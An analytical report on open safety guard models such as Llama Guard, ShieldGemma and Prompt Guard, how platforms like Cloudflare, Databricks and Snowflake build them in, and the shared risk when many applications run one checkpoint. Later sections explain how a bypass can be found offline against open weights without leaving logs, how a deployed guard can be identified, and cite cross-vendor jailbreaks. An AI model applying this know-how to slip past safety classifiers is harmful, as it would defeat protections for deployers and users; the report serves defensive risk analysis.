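# Shared weaknesses from many applications relying on the same few open guard models

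## What open guard models are and how applications use them

A guard model is a classifier that labels what a user sends to a language model, or what the language model sends back, as safe or unsafe. It is separate from the language model it screens (the protected model) and writes none of the answer. An open guard is a guard model whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two of the best known. Organisations that run applications on top of language models (deployers) often use an open guard instead of training their own classifier.

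Applications that run the same guard checkpoint, meaning one exact released set of weights, share its mistakes. If an input gets past the guard in a bank's chatbot, it will probably also get past it in a homework helper that uses the same checkpoint. How much this matters depends largely on how many applications share a guard and how different the alternatives really are.

### One request from start to finish

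*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) set the pattern that most open guards still follow. The paper's example is a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America.

Before the question reaches the protected model, the application pastes it into a template. The template contains a numbered list of hazard categories, with a plain description of what is acceptable under each; an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant; the conversation; and the format for the verdict. The guard is also a language model, so it gives its verdict by continuing the text. It writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories.

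The guard classifies the tiger question as safe, so the application passes it to the protected model, which in the example suggests stealing a tiger from a zoo. The application then fills in the template again with both the question and the answer, and an instruction to judge the assistant. The guard returns "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning.

The guard labels text but does not block it. In its documentation page *Llama Guard*, Mozilla.ai explains that its software wrapper for the model looks for the word "unsafe" in the output, marks the text as invalid if the word appears, and reads the category codes. The deployer then decides what to do, such as showing a refusal message or logging the result.

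Inan and colleagues began with six hazard categories. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* covers fourteen, from violent crimes (S1) to code interpreter abuse (S14). Thirteen of them follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The smaller *Llama-Guard-3-1B* covers only those thirteen.

Deployers can screen prompts, answers or both. The model card for Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, describes the trade-off. Screening the prompt stops a bad request before the protected model processes it. Screening only the answer lets the protected model decline by itself, so the user loses an answer only when that answer is unsafe. In Meta's internal tests, prompt screening reduced safety violations more than answer screening did, but it also increased refusals more.

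### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Behind the one-word verdict there is a number. For Llama Guard 3 it is the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first word. *ShieldGemma* (2024), from a team at Google, uses "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers to the question of whether a text violates a given policy. In its simplest form, which the team used for its reported results, the score is

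p(violation) = exp(LL(Yes)) / (exp(LL(Yes)) + exp(LL(No)))

where LL is the log likelihood of each answer under the model. The deployer picks a threshold and blocks everything above it. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate, the share of harmful items that the guard labels safe. It also produces more false alarms, which are harmless items that the guard labels unsafe.

A guard model's published miss rate can vary widely between test sets, even when its maker runs both tests. On Meta's internal English test of answers, Llama Guard 3 8B missed about 7% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones. On a later in-house test, Llama Guard 3 missed about 35% of harmful English answers, and Llama Guard 4 missed 31%.

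*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports a still worse result, with Llama Guard 4 missing 67% of 43,393 unsafe prompts. But nearly three quarters of those prompts come from a collection of toxic web text, much of it profanity and insults, and Llama Guard has no category for profanity. On violence, which it does cover, the miss rate was 19%. Much of the 67% therefore comes from differences between the guard's policy and the test's, so I would not read it as the rate at which the guard fails to detect content its own policy covers.

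A guard model's results depend on its settings as well as its weights. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that has a third label besides safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the application. Harsh and colleagues found that the same Qwen3Guard checkpoint missed 16% of their unsafe prompts when they counted "controversial" as unsafe, and 53% when they counted it as safe.

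### Content guards and attack detectors

Llama Guard and related models are content guards, which check whether the subject matter is harmful. Other guards check for attempts to manipulate the protected model, whatever the subject. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* distinguishes two kinds of these attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an instruction, usually from the user, meant to override the model's safety features. A prompt injection is placed in third-party material that the application feeds to the model, such as a web page containing an order to recommend one product over all others. The content of that order is not harmful, so a content guard is unlikely to flag it.

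Prompt Guard labels text as benign, injection or jailbreak. Meta suggests applying both attack labels to third-party material but only the jailbreak label to user input, because users need more freedom in their phrasing. In Meta's tests, the model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a dataset outside its training data, but only 71.4% of a set of difficult embedded injections. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes its successor, which has two labels, "benign" and "malicious", and needs no template.

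The two types overlap. Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category for prompts, and *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a single IBM model that checks for harmful content, jailbreaks and errors in answers that draw on retrieved documents. *WildGuard* (2024) covers harmful prompts, including adversarial ones, as well as harmful answers and refusals.

### The main open guards

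Most makers train a general language model further on labelled examples. *ExpGuard* (2026) says WildGuard is based on Mistral 7B, and NVIDIA based its Nemotron Safety Guard on Meta's Llama 3.1. According to NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, IBM's first release was in October 2024.

| Guard | Maker | Released | Base model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B, 1B) | Meta | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B | Harmful prompts and answers |
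| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Meta | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, reduced | Harmful text and images |
| Prompt Guard (86M) | Meta | July 2024 | mDeBERTa-v3 | Jailbreaks and injections |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M, 22M) | Meta | 2025 | BERT-type models | Jailbreaks and injections |
| WildGuard (7B) | Allen Institute for AI | June 2024 | Mistral 7B | Harmful prompts and answers, refusals |
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B, 27B) | Google | July 2024 | Gemma 2 | Harmful prompts and answers |
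| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B, 8B) | IBM | October 2024 | Granite 3.0 | Harm, jailbreaks, retrieval errors |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (8B) | NVIDIA | August 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Harmful prompts and answers, nine languages |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | Alibaba | 2025 | Qwen3 | Harmful prompts and answers, jailbreaks |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B, 120B) | OpenAI | October 2025 | gpt-oss | Any policy the developer writes |

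Several companies released new guards in 2026. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Content Safety in March and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety in June. The June model handles both text and images and is built on Google's Gemma 3 (NVIDIA, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, 2026). IBM replaced Granite Guardian 3.3 with version 4.1 (IBM Research, *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*), which Ollama (2026) dates to April. Mistral released a 3-billion-parameter guard for text and images in August (Mistral, *Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). Meta's developer site lists no Llama Guard after version 4.

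The newer guards let deployers supply their own rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads a written policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content breaks it. A games forum can use it to check for talk of cheating, and a shop can check for fake reviews. Shieldstral takes its policy as a yes-or-no question. Deployers with different policies may still run identical weights, so a variety of policies is weaker evidence of diversity than it seems.

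### Why deployers choose them

Price is the most obvious reason to use an open guard model. Inan and colleagues offered free weights as an alternative to paid services with limited bandwidth. Running the weights still takes hardware, but deployers can use a hosted copy instead. At the rate listed in Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b*, screening a prompt of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) costs about a twentieth of a cent. Privacy is another reason, because a deployer can run the guard on its own machines instead of sending its users' messages to an outside moderation service.

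Guards differ in speed and in the hardware they need. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guards have 1 to 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor to respond quickly; on an ordinary processor, a check takes seconds. Prompt Guard is small enough not to need a graphics processor. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive, and in its own products it uses small classifiers to decide which content should get the slower review.

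Deployers who use an open guard model may save the most on training data. Inan and colleagues had an in-house team of experts label 13,997 prompts and answers. Google paid for three ratings on each of 15,000 examples, and the Qwen team assembled more than 1.19 million samples. Few companies launching a customer-service bot would attempt any of this. But OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a deployer that skips the work may lose some accuracy.

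### Monoculture and two kinds of joint failure

A monoculture exists when many deployers depend on the same component or on a few very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field that grows the same variety.

One measure of how concentrated guard usage is is the effective number of guards, which is one divided by the sum of the squared usage shares. If five guards each have 20% of deployments, the effective number is five. If one has 60% and the other four have 10% each, the sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and the effective number is only 2.5. This measure ignores similarities between guards, so two with nearly the same weaknesses still count as two. Other measures include similarity. The transfer rate is the share of inputs fooling one guard that also fool another. Error correlation is how much more often two guards fail on the same input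 than they would if their failures were independent. If each misses 20% of harmful inputs, both would miss 4% if their failures were independent. If both actually miss 12%, they fail together three times as often as they would by chance.

Joint failure can happen inside one application or across many. Within one application, a deployer might combine an attack detector, a content guard and the protected model's own safety training. The combination helps if each layer catches attacks the others miss. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% get past and the extra layer adds nothing. Meta defends Prompt Guard by arguing that an attacker has to beat both the detector and the protected model, and that the elaborate prompts that beat the model tend to be easier for the detector to spot.

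Applications that use the same guard model may all fail on the same input. Suppose 100 applications have no other defences, and each one's guard misses 10% of harmful inputs. If the guards fail independently, a given harmful input gets through about ten applications, and almost never more than twenty. If the applications share one guard at the same settings, the input has a 10% chance of getting through all 100 and otherwise gets through none. The average is ten in both cases, but only with the shared guard is it realistic for every application to fail at once.

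An application can have layers that complement each other well and still be one of thousands with the same layers in the same order. For open guards, "shared weakness" means this failure across applications. It is harder to notice than a weakness shared by the layers within one application, because a deployer can test its own layers but seldom knows which guards other deployers use.

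## How widely the same few guards are deployed

Some deployers download an open guard's weights and run them, while others buy a platform service that includes a guard. Download counts are public, but they are a poor measure of use. Platform companies name the guard in their documentation but give no customer numbers. This evidence shows that a few guards, above all Meta's, are included in widely sold products, but not what share of applications depends on each one.

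### Download counts

Hugging Face, a website where developers share model weights, shows a monthly download count for most models. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, shows a running total of "pulls" for each model in its separate library.

The March 2025 Hugging Face figures in the table below come from *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 Hugging Face figures come from Qwen's and Meta's model pages. The May 2026 pull counts come from Ollama's library, and the older count comes from Ollama's *Llama Guard 3* page.

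| Guard | Where | Count | Period | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Hugging Face | 335,571 | One month | March 2025 |
| Aegis Permissive | Hugging Face | 1,021,359 | One month | March 2025 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | Hugging Face | 1,334,225 | One month | June 2026 |
| Prompt Guard 86M | Hugging Face | 4,494,080 | Probably 30 days | September 2026 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Ollama | 30,600 | Total to date | March 2025 |
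| Llama Guard 3 | Ollama | 934,800 | Total to date | May 2026 |
| ShieldGemma | Ollama | 864,300 | Total to date | May 2026 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | Ollama | 314,000 | Total to date | May 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Ollama | 138,600 | Total to date | May 2026 |

Prompt Guard's download count is listed without a time period, but Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the last 30 days. The figure is for the original 2024 model, which developers still download in large numbers even though Meta released a successor in 2025.

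Aegis Permissive had three times as many downloads as Llama Guard 3 in March 2025. It is NVIDIA's guard, but NVIDIA made it by further training an earlier Llama Guard, so a ranking by brand would list two models from the same family as competitors. Demand also extends beyond Meta's Llama Guard family. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, which Alibaba built on its own base model, had more than a million downloads in a month.

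The Hugging Face figures cover different models in different months, so they can't be used to calculate market shares or to tell whether any one guard is gaining or losing users.

### What the counts include and miss

Download counts measure requests for files. A deployer that starts 1,000 new servers a day, each of which downloads the guard, would add about 30,000 downloads a month. Another that downloads the guard once, keeps a copy and screens millions of messages with it would add one download in total.

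A model's download count can be far higher than the number of people who chose to use it. Prompt Guard has nearly 4.5 million downloads, 399 likes and about 30 public demonstration apps. Likes are a crude signal, but more than 11,000 downloads per like suggests that automated systems do most of the downloading. Some of those systems may be real products, since a production server can download the model again when it restarts. The count doesn't distinguish them from a test suite that fetches the model every night.

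Ollama's pull counts are an even weaker sign of adoption. Pulls of Llama Guard 3 rose about thirtyfold between March 2025 and May 2026, but old, little-known models had similar totals. Samantha-Mistral, a companion chatbot that nobody had updated in two years, had 930,500 pulls, almost the same as Llama Guard 3, and Xwin-LM had 902,600.

The pull counts also seem to rise with the number of versions, or tags, that Ollama lists for each model. Many models with about 17 tags have around half a million pulls, and many with about 33 have around 900,000. Llama Guard 3 has 33 tags, Granite Guardian has 10 and gpt-oss-safeguard has 3, and their pull counts fall in the same order. There are exceptions, but this is roughly the pattern that automated programs would produce if they fetched every version of every model. Much of the gap between Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard may therefore be unrelated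 to deployers' preferences.

These download counts exclude hosted use, so many applications could call the same hosted copy of a guard without adding to the total. Cloudflare sells access to Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B by the token, so its customers don't download the weights. Microsoft's model catalogue also lists that model. Llama Guard 4 reached NVIDIA's hosting site in May 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* (2025), and NVIDIA's *ShieldGemma Model Card* offers an access key for Google's 9-billion-parameter guard.

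A guard's count also leaves out renamed copies. Yang and colleagues point out that developers often find it more practical to fine-tune an existing guard than to create one. If a developer uploads the fine-tuned model under a new name, it gets its own count and adds nothing to the original's.

The counts can be too high or too low, and nobody outside the hosting companies knows by how much. A large count is decent evidence that a guard is in active use somewhere, but weak evidence of how many organisations use it, and even weaker evidence of how many people's conversations it screens.

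### Platforms that build a guard in

Product documentation is better evidence of which guard a company runs for its customers. Cloudflare, Databricks and Snowflake have all built a version of Llama Guard into their products.

Cloudflare's AI Gateway is a proxy that passes an application's requests to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes an optional feature that screens text with Llama Guard 3 8B, running on Cloudflare's own hardware. Customers who turn it on choose whether to screen prompts, answers or both, and whether to ignore, flag or block matches in each hazard category.

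Liao wrote that Cloudflare planned to add other models to the feature. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* still named Llama Guard 3 8B in November 2025. By August 2026 Cloudflare had added a check for prompt injection, which runs on Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M, also a Meta model.

Firewall for AI, a separate Cloudflare product, inspects traffic on its way to a customer's application without requiring changes to the application's code. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps say the company chose Llama Guard 3 for it because keyword lists miss context and older statistical methods for detecting topics do not properly account for word order. A language model can handle both. They also warn that the model's knowledge stops at a fixed date, so it may miss recent events when it judges claims about elections or living people. This limitation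 affects every customer who relies on those categories.

Cloudflare announced this screening on August 26, 2025, for customers in the firewall's beta programme. According to Cloudflare's *Firewall for AI (beta)*, the detection runs only if the customer enables it, and it only labels prompts. The customer has to write a rule for the firewall to block any.

Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, used an older version. Its *Governance for model serving endpoints (legacy)* names Llama Guard 2-8b, the predecessor of Llama Guard 3, as the safety filter in its AI Gateway (not Cloudflare's product of the same name). Customers can configure the filter for models that Databricks hosts and for models from outside providers. The feature was still in public preview in November 2026, and by then Databricks labelled the whole gateway "legacy" and recommended a newer one. Databricks' documentation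 for Google Cloud named the same filter in August 2026. A customer that uses several clouds to avoid depending on one supplier may therefore still rely on the same guard in each.

In 2024, the cloud data company Snowflake launched Cortex Guard, which it described at the time as "currently powered by Llama Guard 2". Cortex Guard screens the answers of any language model that customers call through Snowflake's main text-generation function. Developers turn it on by adding one setting to a request, and Snowflake recommended that every enterprise do so for its production systems.

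| Product | Guard | What it screens | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Llama Guard 3 8B; Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M for injections | Prompts, answers or both | No, customer enables it |
| Cloudflare Firewall for AI | Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | No, customer enables it and writes the rules |
| Databricks AI Gateway (legacy) | Llama Guard 2 8B | Prompts and answers | No, customer configures it |
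| Snowflake Cortex Guard | Llama Guard 2 at launch | Answers | No, developer sets it in each request |

None of the four is on by default, so the number of customers on a platform is only an upper limit on how many use its guard. Cloudflare, for example, could have many AI Gateway customers but only a small fraction with Guardrails on. None of the three companies says what fraction of its customers use its guard.

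### Dependence that customers do not see

Suppose a retailer buys a shopping assistant from one software company and a complaints chatbot from another. The products use different language models, which somewhat reassures the retailer's security team. But both vendors send their traffic through Cloudflare's AI Gateway with Guardrails turned on, so Llama Guard 3 8B screens both products. The retailer has no contract with Cloudflare or Meta through which it would learn this.

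The way platforms sell these services makes such cases more likely. Liao lists uniform moderation across models and providers as a benefit of the gateway, and Radwan and Deschamps tell customers that they can define their guardrails once and apply them everywhere. This is convenient for customers, but it also means that a company can replace OpenAI's model with Google's and keep the same guard. Applications that use many different models may therefore still rely on the same few guards.

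People who use the finished application learn even less. When Cloudflare's gateway blocks a prompt, it returns a message about "security configurations". Snowflake's message names Cortex Guard, Snowflake's own brand. A developer with access to the platform account can find out more, because Cloudflare's logs show Llama Guard's verdict and Snowflake publishes the model's name. But account holders tend not to pass this information on, so a vendor's customers would have to know to ask for it.

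Customers of one platform also share the software around the guard. No setting makes Cloudflare's gateway check for code interpreter abuse, the fourteenth Llama Guard 3 category. Databricks' built-in filter reads only the text in a chat request and skips images, audio and video. Cloudflare's firewall gives each analysis two seconds and then proceeds with whichever checks have finished. These decisions may be reasonable, but they apply to every customer who uses the feature, while a deployer who downloaded the same weights could have decided differently.

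If Cloudflare's gateway gets no reply from the guard, it blocks the request when the customer has set at least one category to "block". If the customer has chosen only to flag content, the request goes through unchecked. An outage at the company that hosts the guard could therefore stop some applications and leave others unscreened at the same time, even without an attacker or a flaw in the model.

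The platform also controls the model version. Cloudflare reserves the right to change the model behind Guardrails. Every user of the feature stays on the current checkpoint until Cloudflare makes a change, which would move them all to a new one.

Cloudflare's own products also overlap, on a smaller scale. Its firewall and gateway both screen content with Llama Guard 3, so a customer who turns on screening in both as two layers of defence will mostly get the same verdict on a prompt twice. The gateway still adds some protection because it can also screen answers.

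### Moves away from built-in open guards

Some of the same companies have begun to offer alternatives. Nasi's *Expanding agent governance with Unity Gateway* describes the Databricks product that replaces the legacy gateway. Its guardrails use LLM judges, which are general language models given a text and written instructions on what to look for. Databricks provides judges for harmful content, personal data, prompt injection and several other problems. Customers can edit each judge's prompt, change its model, or write their own judges. The feature was still in beta when Nasi announced it.

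This arrangement permits far more variety than a fixed Llama Guard 2 filter, since two companies could use different models with different instructions. How much variety results depends on how many customers change the prompt and model Databricks supplies, and Nasi gives no figures. If most customers keep the defaults, they will share a new component in place of Llama Guard 2.

On May 1, Snowflake (2026) instead announced guardrails that use its own language model, which it trained on examples of prompt injection. They inspect material that an AI agent retrieves with its tools, such as a file from a public code repository, before the agent's main model reads it. Administrators of accounts on the Enterprise edition or above can turn them on with one setting. A simpler layer of protection beneath them is always on for all users of two Snowflake products, Cortex Code and Snowflake Intelligence.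 Part of it compares incoming text with known injection techniques.

The new guardrails do a different job from Cortex Guard, which checks answers for harmful content. Snowflake's announcement does not mention Cortex Guard, so it is not evidence that the company has dropped Llama Guard. The always-on layer is more uniform than anything in the table above. Customers of those two products get it without choosing or enabling it, which is good for coverage but gives them all the same first line of defence.

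Many deployers do not use an open guard. *GuardReasoner*, a 2025 paper that introduces an open guard, classes closed commercial services separately and lists OpenAI's, Microsoft Azure's and Perspective's among them. According to the paper, companies can build such services by fine-tuning a model for the task or by prompting a general model such as GPT-4o. Large AI companies such as OpenAI also screen their own products with private classifiers.

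Closed filters reduce the share of applications that depend on open guards, but they don't necessarily reduce concentration. If thousands of companies leave their cloud provider's standard filter in place, they share its mistakes, just as Llama Guard's users share Llama Guard's. The main relevant difference is that outsiders can't download a closed filter and study it at leisure. A fall in Llama Guard's share would therefore mean less monoculture only if its former users spread out over several guards with different weaknesses.

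### Measuring concentration

With real usage shares, one could calculate the effective number of guards as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so a long list of rarely used guards hardly raises the effective number.

In a hypothetical market, five guards have 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of deployments. The squares of these shares are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.265. One divided by 0.265 is about 3.8, so the market is as concentrated as one in which about 3.8 guards have equal shares.

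The sum of squares is the chance that two deployments picked at random run the same guard, here 26.5%. It is also the average share of deployments that a flaw would expose if someone found it by testing a randomly chosen application and it worked on every deployment of that guard. An attacker who found such a flaw in the most popular guard would expose 40% of this market, so the largest single share is worth reporting next to the effective number.

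The effective number depends heavily on what counts as one guard. If the guard with 15% is a fine-tuned copy of the leader and has kept nearly all of its weaknesses, counting the two as one gives a share of 55% and lowers the effective number to 2.6. If the leader's 40% is instead made up of two versions with 20% each, and they fail on quite different inputs, counting them separately raises the number to 5.4. The right count depends on the transfer rate between the guards, which only testing can establish.

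It also matters whether a guard's share is measured by applications or by requests. A guard could run in 10% of applications and still screen most of the world's chatbot traffic, if one of those applications is very large. The share of applications is more useful for estimating how many organisations a single flaw would affect, and the share of requests for estimating how many conversations. With either measure, counting platforms instead of guards would be misleading, because three platforms running the same checkpoint would be counted separately even though they all rely on one guard.

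Nobody appears to have published market shares for guard models under any of these definitions. Applying the formula to Ollama's May 2026 download totals for the four guards in the table gives an effective number of 2.9, but this figure means very little because automated pulls seem to account for much of the totals and hosted use is not counted.

Private companies hold better data. Cloudflare, NVIDIA and other hosts could publish monthly requests and active customers for each guard checkpoint. Platforms could also report how many customers have turned a guard on, and how many of those block content instead of only flagging it. A survey of deployers would have to cover the rest, including those that run their own copy, use a closed filter or have no guard. It would need to ask for the exact checkpoint, categories and threshold, because "Llama Guard" alone could mean any of several models.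 Researchers can sometimes identify an application's guard from outside, but a survey using that method would miss a great deal.

Meta may already be closest to knowing how widely self-hosted copies of Prompt Guard are used. Anyone who requests the model's weights on Hugging Face has to give Meta a name, a country and an affiliation, so Meta could count the organisations that have asked for it. That number can't be worked out from the total of 4.5 million downloads.

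## Why one bypass works on every application that runs the same guard

A guard's usage share matters because all its copies fail on the same inputs. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a single vulnerability in a general-purpose model that powers many applications can cause harm in several sectors at once. It is easier to tell when two copies of a guard will agree, because a guard usually outputs only a label.

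### Identical copies and identical verdicts

A guard checkpoint is a fixed calculation. The software splits the text into tokens, runs them through the stored weights and produces a score. The calculation doesn't depend on who runs it, so two deployers with the same weights, template and threshold get the same score and verdict for the same text. Someone who finds a bypass against one copy can use it unchanged on the other.

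Repeated tests support this. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 and three other screens on 24 scenarios. Three runs of the test, with the randomness in text generation turned off, gave identical results.

Two copies of the same guard can give the same prompt slightly different scores, because computers round each intermediate sum and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) examines this problem in a text classifier by keeping the trained model fixed and varying only the conditions under which it runs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the most common source of these differences in language models is the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. Rounding should matter only when a score is almost exactly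 at the threshold. If a bypass lowers a harmful prompt's score from 0.95 to 0.10, rounding differences won't be large enough to get the prompt blocked.

Larger differences can arise between hosting companies. The same paper notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently at different hosts. Possible reasons include different templates and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). Two deployers who both say they run Llama Guard 3 8B may therefore be running slightly different calculations, which could stop some bypasses from working on both, though only by chance.

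### Finding a flaw offline

Someone looking for a flaw in a closed filter has to send every attempt to the company that runs it, so even failed attempts could leave a record. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, describes how the company stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, looks for repeated harmful requests, and has employees review flagged cases. It can then suspend the customer's access.

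With an open guard, an attacker can make those thousand attempts on their own computer, so no deployer will have a record of them. The first version a deployer receives may be the one that works. The guard will label it safe, so its log won't show anything unusual.

The attacker also needs to know which guard an application uses. Some platforms publish this, and Yang and colleagues showed that outsiders can infer from an application's refusals which open guard it runs.

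Offline testing shows whether a text gets past the guard, but not whether the protected model will comply with it. If that model is also open, the attacker can test the two together in private, but if it is closed, the attacker has to try the text on a live service, where someone may notice.

### Settings that change the verdict

Some differences between deployers can make the same checkpoint give different verdicts on the same message.

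The simplest difference between applications that run the same guard is the threshold, the score above which they block a prompt. If a bypass lowers a harmful prompt's score to 0.30, an application with a threshold of 0.5 will let it through, while one with a threshold of 0.2 will block it. But many deployers read only the word "safe" or "unsafe", so they all effectively use a threshold of about 0.5. Those that choose a much lower one get more false alarms. Different thresholds also give less protection against someone who has the weights, because that person can see the score as well as the label.

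An application might clean a message before the guard screens it, for example by removing unusual formatting. This can restore the correct verdict if the bypass depends on how the text is written, but it won't help against a bypass in ordinary prose. Cloudflare also changes what the guard receives by splitting long prompts and answers into chunks and screening each one separately, so its verdict could differ from that of a deployer who gives the same guard the whole text. But all users of Cloudflare's feature get the same splitting, so it creates no differences among them.

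Private fine-tuning changes the weights, so attackers can't test the exact model offline, although they can still test its public parent. How much protection this gives depends on how many of the parent's errors survive. Yang and colleagues took inputs that the original Llama Guard wrongly flagged as unsafe and tested them on two Aegis guards, which NVIDIA fine-tuned from Llama Guard. One Aegis guard produced refusals at least as often as the original, and the other about 90% as often. These were false alarms, so they are only indirect evidence about bypasses, but they suggest that a fine-tuned copy can keep many of its parent's quirks.

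Two companies that fine-tune the same guard on the same data may still end up with somewhat different weaknesses. *Same Text, Different Prediction* cites earlier research showing that the same training recipe can produce different models when run twice, because the result depends on random starting values and the order of the examples. Someone would have to test both copies to find out how much their weaknesses differ.

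If a deployer removes a hazard category from the template, the verdict can change because the guard is no longer instructed to check for that category. If the deployer keeps the category but ignores the code the guard returns for it, or flags the category without blocking it, the verdict stays the same and only what the application does in response changes.

An application that has switched off a category in its guard already lets that kind of content through, so an attacker doesn't need a bypass. An estimate of how many applications a bypass exposes should leave these applications out.

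### Defences that change only the consequence

A second screen on the protected model's answer helps because it judges text that the attacker controls only indirectly, but it does not change the guard's verdict on the prompt. If the same checkpoint screens both prompt and answer, a type of harm that it handles badly may get past it twice.

Giving the second screen more information can help a great deal. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* tested 24 scenarios in which the danger of an AI agent's action depended on the situation, in areas such as finance and data management. Llama Guard 4 received only the proposed action and caught none of the 24. A general language model that also received the current state of the system caught all of them, without false alarms on the harmless cases. The same language model caught none when it had only the action and a fixed policy, so the extra information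 made the difference. The test was small and used scenarios where context was decisive, so the perfect score is not an estimate of how well such a screen would work in general.

A screen may also run without blocking anything. When an application requests a streamed answer, which is sent piece by piece, one of Cloudflare's two interfaces checks the answer and logs the result, but the user still receives all of it. The deployer might mistake this check for a second layer of protection.

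The protected model may refuse a harmful request that the guard let through, but evidence from real attackers suggests that deployers should not rely on this too heavily. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Cisco's security researchers collected from attackers' computers. The models' safeguards gave little protection, and attackers mostly told the model that they had permission. One attacker who met resistance switched to an uncensored model. Someone attacking a bank's chatbot can't do that, because the bank chooses the model. The logs also come from people using AI tools to write malicious software or run criminal campaigns, so they don't give a refusal rate for customer-service applications.

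Different companies' models can also fail on the same request. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* listed eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as affected by a jailbreak that worked on them with almost the same wording. DeepSeek disputed that this was a vulnerability in its system, and some vendors changed their services in response. The notice concerns protected models and does not report any attacks, but it shows that a deployer who uses a different protected model from others may still be vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

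The last defence is to limit what the application can do. A homework helper with no access to other systems can write something harmful but can't send it to anyone. An agent that issues refunds could cost a shop a lot of money unless the shop caps refunds or has an employee approve each one. These limits don't change the guard's verdict, but they still work when both the guard and the protected model fail.

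### A simple model of reach

The number of applications that a single bypass opens depends on how many run the guard and on what other defences they have. A simple estimate is

R = N·a·(s + (1−s)·t)

N is the number of applications with a guard, and s is the share of them that run the guard the attacker found the bypass for. The transfer rate t is the chance that the bypass also works on another guard, and a is the chance that an application's remaining defences also fail once its guard has failed.

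The part in brackets is the share of applications whose guard fails. It includes every application that runs the shared guard, plus a fraction t of the others. The factor a limits this share to the applications where nothing else stops the request.

Suppose, using invented values, that 400 of 1,000 applications run the shared guard, the other 600 run different guards, and each application's other defences fail 30% of the time. A bypass for the shared guard then succeeds against 120 of the 400. If it also gets past the guards on 3% of the other applications (t = 0.03), it succeeds against about 5 of those, for a total of about 125. If t is 0.35, it succeeds against 63 of them, for a total of 183.

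The table shows what happens if the guard's share or the failure rate of the other defences is halved.

| Guard's share (s) | Other defences fail (a) | Reach if t = 0.03 | Reach if t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 125 | 183 |
| 20% | 30% | 67 | 144 |
| 40% | 15% | 63 | 92 |

Halving the share of applications that run the guard cuts a bypass's reach by nearly half when the transfer rate to other guards is low, but by only about a fifth when it is high. Moving deployers to other guards therefore helps much less if those guards have similar weaknesses. Better defences behind the guard reduce reach proportionally, whatever the transfer rate.

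The model's most doubtful assumption is that a is the same everywhere. If it isn't, even an accurate average for a could give a badly wrong estimate of reach. Suppose the applications that run the shared guard belong mostly to small companies with few other defences. Their a might be 50% and everyone else's about 17%, which still averages 30% overall. With t at 0.03, reach would then be 203 instead of 125. If the shared guard's users were instead unusually careful, their a might be 10% and everyone else's about 43%, and reach would be 48.

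The formula also gives only an average, which here is 120 applications. If the 400 applications that share the guard also use the same protected model and the same other defences, the request gets through all 400 or none. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses such joint failures for AI safety techniques in general.

The remaining assumptions are easier to adjust:

- The bypass works on every copy of the shared guard. If different thresholds, text cleaning and the like stop it on a fifth of the copies, reach with t at 0.03 falls from 125 to about 101.
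- The attacker tries once. If each try had an independent 30% chance of getting past the remaining defences, three tries would succeed 66% of the time, and reach would rise from 125 to about 275.
- One value of t describes all the other guards. A fine-tuned copy of the shared guard probably needs a much higher value than an unrelated one.

R counts applications, not harm. It gives a chatbot that recommends films the same weight as an agent with access to patient records.

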